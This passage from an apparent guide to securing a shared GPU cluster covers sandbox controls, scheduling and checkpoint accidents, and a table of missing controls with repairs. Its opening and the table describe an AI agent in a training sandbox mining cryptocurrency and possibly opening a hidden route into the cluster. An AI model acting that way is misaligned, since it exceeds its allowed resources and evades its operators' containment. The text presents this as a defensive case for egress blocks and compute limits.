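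In response, the team collected and wrote examples of unsafe situations, hid similar opportunities for unsafe behavior in ordinary tasks, and prepared safe solutions for the model to learn from. This may make the next version less likely to mine. But a different model in the same sandbox would still be able to, so the team should first pause the run and block the sandboxes' outgoing traffic.

The laboratory should remove spare compute from the sandboxes. The model needs GPUs to produce its answers, but the code it writes to repair a program usually needs only a CPU. If the sandboxes run on machines without GPUs, and each has a limit on processor time, an agent will have very little compute for mining cryptocurrency.

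### Ordinary accidents

Operators probably spend more time on mistakes than on any of these. Suppose a researcher in the language team starts sixteen jobs at 6 p.m. on Friday, each using 64 GPUs for 72 hours. The other teams' GPUs are idle, so the scheduler lends them out and the jobs fill the cluster. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the medical team finds its whole share occupied until 6 p.m., a loss of 2,304 GPU-hours. The researcher broke no rules, because nobody had set a borrowing limit or let lenders reclaim their GPUs.

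The earliest sign is that a team has jobs waiting while it is using less than its quota. An alert for this could have reached the operators on Saturday if Ana's overnight job was already in the queue. Operators who get the alert can ask the researcher to save and stop some of the jobs, and can then turn on reclaiming.

Overwritten checkpoints can do more damage, because people may not notice them for weeks. Suppose Ana copies a colleague's settings file and forgets to change the output folder. Her job's first checkpoint has the same name as her colleague's and overwrites it. If the scheduler later evicts the colleague's job, it restarts from Ana's weights, and its results are worthless even though no error message appears. Checking the file's hash against the audit log before each restart would catch the mistake, and operators could then restore the old file if they have a backup. Ana's job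 could not have overwritten the checkpoint if it had permission to write only to a new folder of its own.

A typing mistake can also stop everyone's work. If Ana means to save a 140-gigabyte model every two hours but types two minutes, her ten-hour job will try to write 300 checkpoints, or 42 terabytes. Once the shared storage is full, other people's jobs can't save either. A storage quota for each team would limit the problem to the medical team, and a warning at 80% would give Ana time to fix the setting.

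A laboratory with none of these controls can't add them all in a week, so it should first close the openings a stranger could use, then limit what each job can reach, and then separate colleagues from each other. The table follows roughly that order, with accidents at the end.

| Missing control | Typical harm | Earliest visible sign | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication on the job service | Strangers use the GPUs and steal passwords | A job that nobody recognises, or GPU memory in use with no job booked | Block outside access, then require authentication |
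| A check on who owns the output bucket | A model goes to an attacker | A finished upload with no new file in the laboratory's own storage | Update the upload software and name a bucket the laboratory owns |
| A block on outgoing traffic from an agent's code | Mining, or a hidden route into the cluster | A firewall alert that coincides with the agent's actions | Pause the run and cut off the sandboxes |
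| A separate account for each job, with limited rights | A submitter reads or deletes forbidden data | An account opens a dataset that no request named | Replace the default account |
| Separation between colleagues' jobs | Weeks of unexplained failures | One machine fails repeatedly, or its software differs from the approved image | Stop the job, save the evidence and rebuild the machines |
| A borrowing limit and a way to reclaim GPUs | One team fills the cluster | Another team waits while using less than its quota | Stop some of the borrowing jobs |
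| Protection against overwriting | A job loses its checkpoint or restarts from the wrong one | A file's hash differs from the recorded one | Stop the job and restore the file from a backup |
| A storage quota for each team | Nobody can save | Free space falls much faster than usual | Pause the job that is writing the most |
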